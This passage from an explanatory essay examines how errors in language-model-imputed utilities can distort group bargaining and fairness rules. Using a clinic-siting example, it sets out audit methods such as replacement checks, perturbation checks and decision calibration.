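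*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) prompts a language model with a person's opinion and uses the probability it then gives to a statement as that person's utility, instead of a separate approval score. One of the paper's methods finds the lottery over statements with the highest Nash product. Blair and Larson prove that no set of people could use its proportional share of the lottery's probability to get a lottery its members prefer. But the proof concerns the imputed utilities, so it gives no protection if a statement's probability poorly predicts someone's approval.

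A lottery reduces the harm in the clinic example only slightly. With B's utility for X imputed as 0.5, the best lottery gives X a probability of 87.5% and Z a probability of 12.5%. B's real expected utility is then 0.375, still 0.275 less than B would get from Y.

Other systems use rankings, which remove errors of scale but also discard how strongly people feel. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform of the same name, where AI agents rank proposed statements on behalf of their users and a voting rule picks the winner. The agents' opinions were more alike when they relied on what they already remembered about their users (average similarity 0.745) than when they first interviewed them about the topic (0.649), on a measure where 1 means the same direction of meaning. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, so the size of the difference is uncertain. In one discussion,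 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase.

### When a fairness rule harms the group it should protect

A fairness rule meant to help the worst-off group also depends on assumed utilities. Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019) prove in *Protecting the Protected Group* that such a rule can make the disadvantaged group worse off if those assumptions are wrong.

In their example, a bank approves 60% of applicants from group C and 40% from group D. Group C's loans are small and bring each borrower a benefit of 0.5, while group D's bring a benefit of 1. The average benefit per applicant is 0.30 in C and 0.40 in D, so C is worse off. However, the regulator assumes that every loan is worth the same, sees only the difference in approval rates, and requires the bank to make them equal. If the bank settles on 50% for both groups, C's average benefit falls to 0.25 and D's rises to 0.50.

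Ben-Porat and colleagues also prove that a rule equalising the groups' welfare helps the disadvantaged group whenever the assumed and real utilities agree on which group is disadvantaged. This holds even if the regulator is wrong about the size of the gap between the groups.

Maximin can fail in the same way in the clinic example. If the model imputes utilities for A that are only 40% of the real ones, A appears to get 0.36 from X and 0.26 from Y. A then appears to be the worse-off party at Y, so maximin moves the clinic to X. B, which did as well as A at Y, falls to 0.3 and becomes the worse-off party.

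*Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions* (2025) studies voting rules that are given people's real rankings but only predictions of their utilities. It proves that any rule that does very well when the predictions are right must risk a very poor choice when they are wrong.

### The nearest tests of bargaining

We found no study that imputes the utilities of real demographic groups, uses those utilities in a bargain, and measures what each group gains or loses. The three checks below are therefore proposals, although researchers have tested parts of them in other settings.

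The closest bargaining experiments gave the parties' payoffs to the model. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had Qwen3-Next-80B represent three groups with known payoffs and fallbacks. One representative proposed a plan, and all three had to approve it. Across 120 proposals, the representatives approved all 37 that helped every group. Each of the other 83 would have reduced one group's points, and that group's representative always voted no. In an earlier study with GPT-4.1, majority voting passed 15 of 24 proposals, all of which left one group worse off, while unanimity passed only two.

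A veto seems to protect a group well if its representative knows the group's payoffs, but it may fail if those payoffs are imputed. If B's real fallback were 0.35 and the model imputed B's utility for X as 0.5, B's representative would approve X even though B would be better off with no agreement.

A group can lose out even when its representative knows exactly what it wants. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions in which AI agents represented simulated people and divided a budget among four priorities. The final budget was closer to a person's own preference if that person had told the agent to write longer messages, cooperate less, or state numbers. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, as did agents based on Claude Opus 5 compared with those based on four other models. A group whose members tend to ask for more cooperative agents could therefore get less of what they want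 without any imputation error.

People may also treat AI representatives differently. In a three-player bargaining game with 2,234 participants, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round than those labelled as human (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026, *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*). Human participants made every decision, so only the label differed. A check of utilities alone would miss both kinds of loss.

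### The replacement check

The most direct check replaces a group's imputed utilities with ones its members have stated, and looks at whether the outcome changes:

1. Choose the outcome using imputed utilities and fallbacks for every group.
2. Ask a random sample from one group for its real utilities and fallback.
3. Put these in place of the imputed ones and choose the outcome again.
4. Compare how much the group values the two outcomes, using its members' own answers.
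5. Repeat for each of the other groups, and then replace all the groups' figures at once.

If the model imputed B's utility for X as 0.5, replacing the imputed figures with B's own answers moves the clinic from X to Y. Based on those answers, the imputation would have lowered B's utility by 0.35.

The last step matters because two errors can hide each other. Suppose the model overstates both B's utility for X and A's fallback, as in the earlier examples. If the auditor corrects only one group's figures, the other group's error still makes X win, so each error seems harmless. The auditor sees that the clinic should go to Y only after correcting both.

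Correcting the errors for only one group can even make the result worse. Suppose the model overstates B's utility for X as 0.5 but understates A's as 0.8. The product for X is 0.40, so Y wins and nobody loses. Correcting A alone raises the product to 0.45 and moves the clinic to X. The auditor should therefore calculate every group's gain or loss after each replacement. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) does something similar for individuals, using real choices to estimate how each person's participation affects everyone else's welfare when developers train a model on people's combined preferences. In a dataset of 2,387 people, three ways of combining preferences left some people worse off.

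The closest precedent is an experiment by Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*. They used 1,662 discussions in which people wrote opinions, read a draft statement for the group, and criticised it before a model revised it. The researchers trained language models on some of the criticisms, then replaced one or all of the criticisms in other discussions with the models' versions. They considered a model a good representative if the people it represented would value the final statement as much as one based on their own words.

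Untrained models clearly lowered the value of the final statement for the people they replaced, while trained ones lowered it little or not at all. But another model estimated these values, so a bias shared by both models could go unnoticed. Jarrett and colleagues also observed that the system tended to disregard unusual criticisms, so replacing one person's criticism may appear harmless because the system would have ignored it anyway. The researchers reported averages and did not compare demographic groups.

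Interviewing is the most demanding part of the replacement check. If individual utilities have a standard deviation of 0.3, interviewing 30 members of B gives a margin of error of about 0.11, which is enough to distinguish B's real utility for X, 0.3, from the 0.47 at which X would win, assuming the utility for Y is right. A closer contest would need many more interviews. The check therefore makes most sense for a random sample of decisions.

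To reduce the number of interviews needed, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, replace simulated answers with real ones where the expected error is largest, giving priority to people whom the simulation represents worst. With real answers for 20% of comparisons, their method closed 75 to 86% of the gap in average predictive performance between models trained only on simulated answers and models trained only on real ones. However, the people in that test were fictional and the "real" answers were synthetic. The method also estimates errors from other language models' predictions, so it can miss a mistake that all of them make. For a bargain, an analyst would also want to choose questions by their effect on the outcome. In the clinic example, B's utility for X is worth checking before its utility for Z, even if the expected errors are the same.

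### The perturbation check

An auditor who can't conduct new interviews can test how easily the outcome changes:

1. For each group's utilities and fallback, set an interval that probably contains the real value, based on a small sample or on errors in earlier questions.
2. Draw a random value from each interval and choose the outcome again.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Count how often the outcome changes, and record how much each group loses when it does.

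Suppose B's utilities for X and Y could each be up to 0.2 higher or lower than in the first table, with every value in that range equally likely. The outcome changes in 38% of draws under the sum, 13% under the Nash solution and less than 1% under maximin. The auditor would then know to check B's utilities for these sites, particularly if the decision uses a sum.

Once the intervals exist, this check needs only computing time, but intervals based on earlier questions may be too narrow for a new topic. If the outcome changes, the available information isn't enough to determine which outcome is right.

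Drawing each value independently can also misstate the risk. If the real errors all multiply B's utilities by the same factor, the Nash solution is safer than the check indicates. It is less safe if the model tends to overstate B's utility for X whenever it understates B's utility for Y.

An auditor can avoid assumptions about how errors are correlated by working out the worst case. In the clinic example, the Nash solution stays at Y as long as every estimated gain is within 11% of its real value. The permitted error shrinks with more parties because the errors multiply. If Y's product exceeded X's by the same ratio in a bargain among ten groups, each estimate would have to be within about 2%.

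The analyst can also use the intervals to choose more cautiously. *Fair and Welfare-Efficient Constrained Multi-matchings under Uncertainty* (2024) presents a method for problems such as assigning papers to reviewers. It chooses the allocation that is best for the worst-off group if every uncertain value is as bad as its interval allows. Suppose the model imputes B's utility as 0.5 for X and 0.65 for Y, each plus or minus 0.2. B's utility could then be as low as 0.3 for X and 0.45 for Y, so this method would choose Y even though the Nash solution would choose X.

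### Decision calibration

When a model feeds many similar decisions, an auditor can check its predictions only where they affect the choice. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) call this decision calibration in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*. Predictions are decision calibrated for a given decision-maker if the average loss that the predictions imply equals the average loss that really follows. In symbols,

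average of ℓ(predicted outcome, choice) = average of ℓ(real outcome, choice),

where ℓ is the loss from making that choice when that outcome occurs. The definition covers a whole collection of decision-makers with different losses, and requires the equation to hold for the choices that would suit any of them.

Suppose a council uses imputed utilities to accept or reject 200 proposals, and later asks group B how much it would gain from each.

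| Proposals | Number | B's average imputed gain | B's average real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 100 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Rejected | 100 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| All | 200 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

B's signed error over all the proposals is zero, but the model overestimates B's gains from the accepted proposals by 0.2 and underestimates B's gains from the rejected ones by the same amount. Random errors can produce this pattern, because choosing the proposals with the highest predictions tends to select overestimates. The rejected proposals need checking too, since the council may have turned down some that B would have liked.

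Zhao and colleagues propose an algorithm that corrects predictions much as the multicalibration algorithm does, but groups cases by the choice they lead to instead of by demographic traits. At each step, it looks for the division of cases by choice with the largest average errors.

Decision calibration guarantees that the decision-maker knows in advance how large the average loss will be, and can't reduce it by following the choices that would suit another decision-maker in the collection. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) adds that once predictions are decision calibrated, acting as if they were true is the best policy in the worst case.

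Zhao and colleagues tested the method on images of skin lesions, where a hospital had to decide whether to treat a patient. Before the correction, the real loss was generally much greater than the predicted loss. Afterwards the two almost matched, and accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points. The improvement was smaller on a test with 1,000 image categories.

Full calibration of predictions with many possible outcomes can require an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. The data needed for decision calibration grows much more slowly when each decision has a limited number of options. However, *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that no computationally efficient method can check every possible decision in general, even with only two options. An auditor who already knows the council's rule avoids most of this problem because they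 need to check only one way of dividing the proposals.

These guarantees concern averages over all cases, not individual decisions, so they are of little use for a single bargain over a clinic. Like ordinary calibration, decision calibration can also hold overall but fail within a group, so the auditor has to make the comparison separately for each group, as in the table. *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions* (2026) does this for medical decisions, checking predictions within groups defined by age, sex and disease. It does not check intersections of these groups, such as older women. It also keeps groups with as few as five patients in each of the two datasets used for correction and validation, and an average over so few patients is very noisy.

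### If utilities can't be compared between people

Many economists have objected that utilities can't be compared between people. If A's residents rate a site 0.6 and B's rate it 0.3, A may benefit more, or its residents may just use higher numbers. Neither group's choices can show which is true. Bakker and colleagues assumed for simplicity that their participants' utilities were comparable.

The objection is serious for the sum and for maximin. In the clinic example, Y has the highest sum only if one unit of B's utility is worth between 0.71 and 1.4 units of A's. Below that range X has the highest sum, and above it Z does. The Nash solution doesn't require such an exchange rate, because changing one party's units multiplies every product by the same number. It still requires information about how much more a party likes one option than another, which a ranking doesn't provide.

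One response is to rescale the utilities, for instance by dividing each group's by its highest value. This corrects the sum when the model has halved B's utilities, and Y wins again by 1.44 to 1.33. But treating every group's best option as equally valuable is a moral choice, and an error in that option's utility now affects all of the group's figures. The objection also applies to the encouraging result by Ben-Porat and colleagues, because identifying the disadvantaged group already requires comparing the groups.

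The replacement check is well supported, because B's own answers show that it prefers Y to X, and an auditor can confirm this by asking B's members to choose between the two sites. But the auditor can't say that B's loss of 0.35 outweighs A's gain of 0.25. The loss is 39% of B's best possible gain and the gain is 28% of A's, but comparing these shares depends on the same moral choice as rescaling.

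The perturbation check works under the Nash solution as long as each interval is in the group's own units. If the site is instead chosen by summing the groups' gains, the auditor must also vary the exchange rate between groups, and no interview can narrow its range. If plausible rates lead to different sites, more accurate imputation won't settle the choice. Decision calibration needs an exchange rate only if the loss function adds different groups' losses together, so the auditor can compare each group's predicted gains with its own real gains without one.
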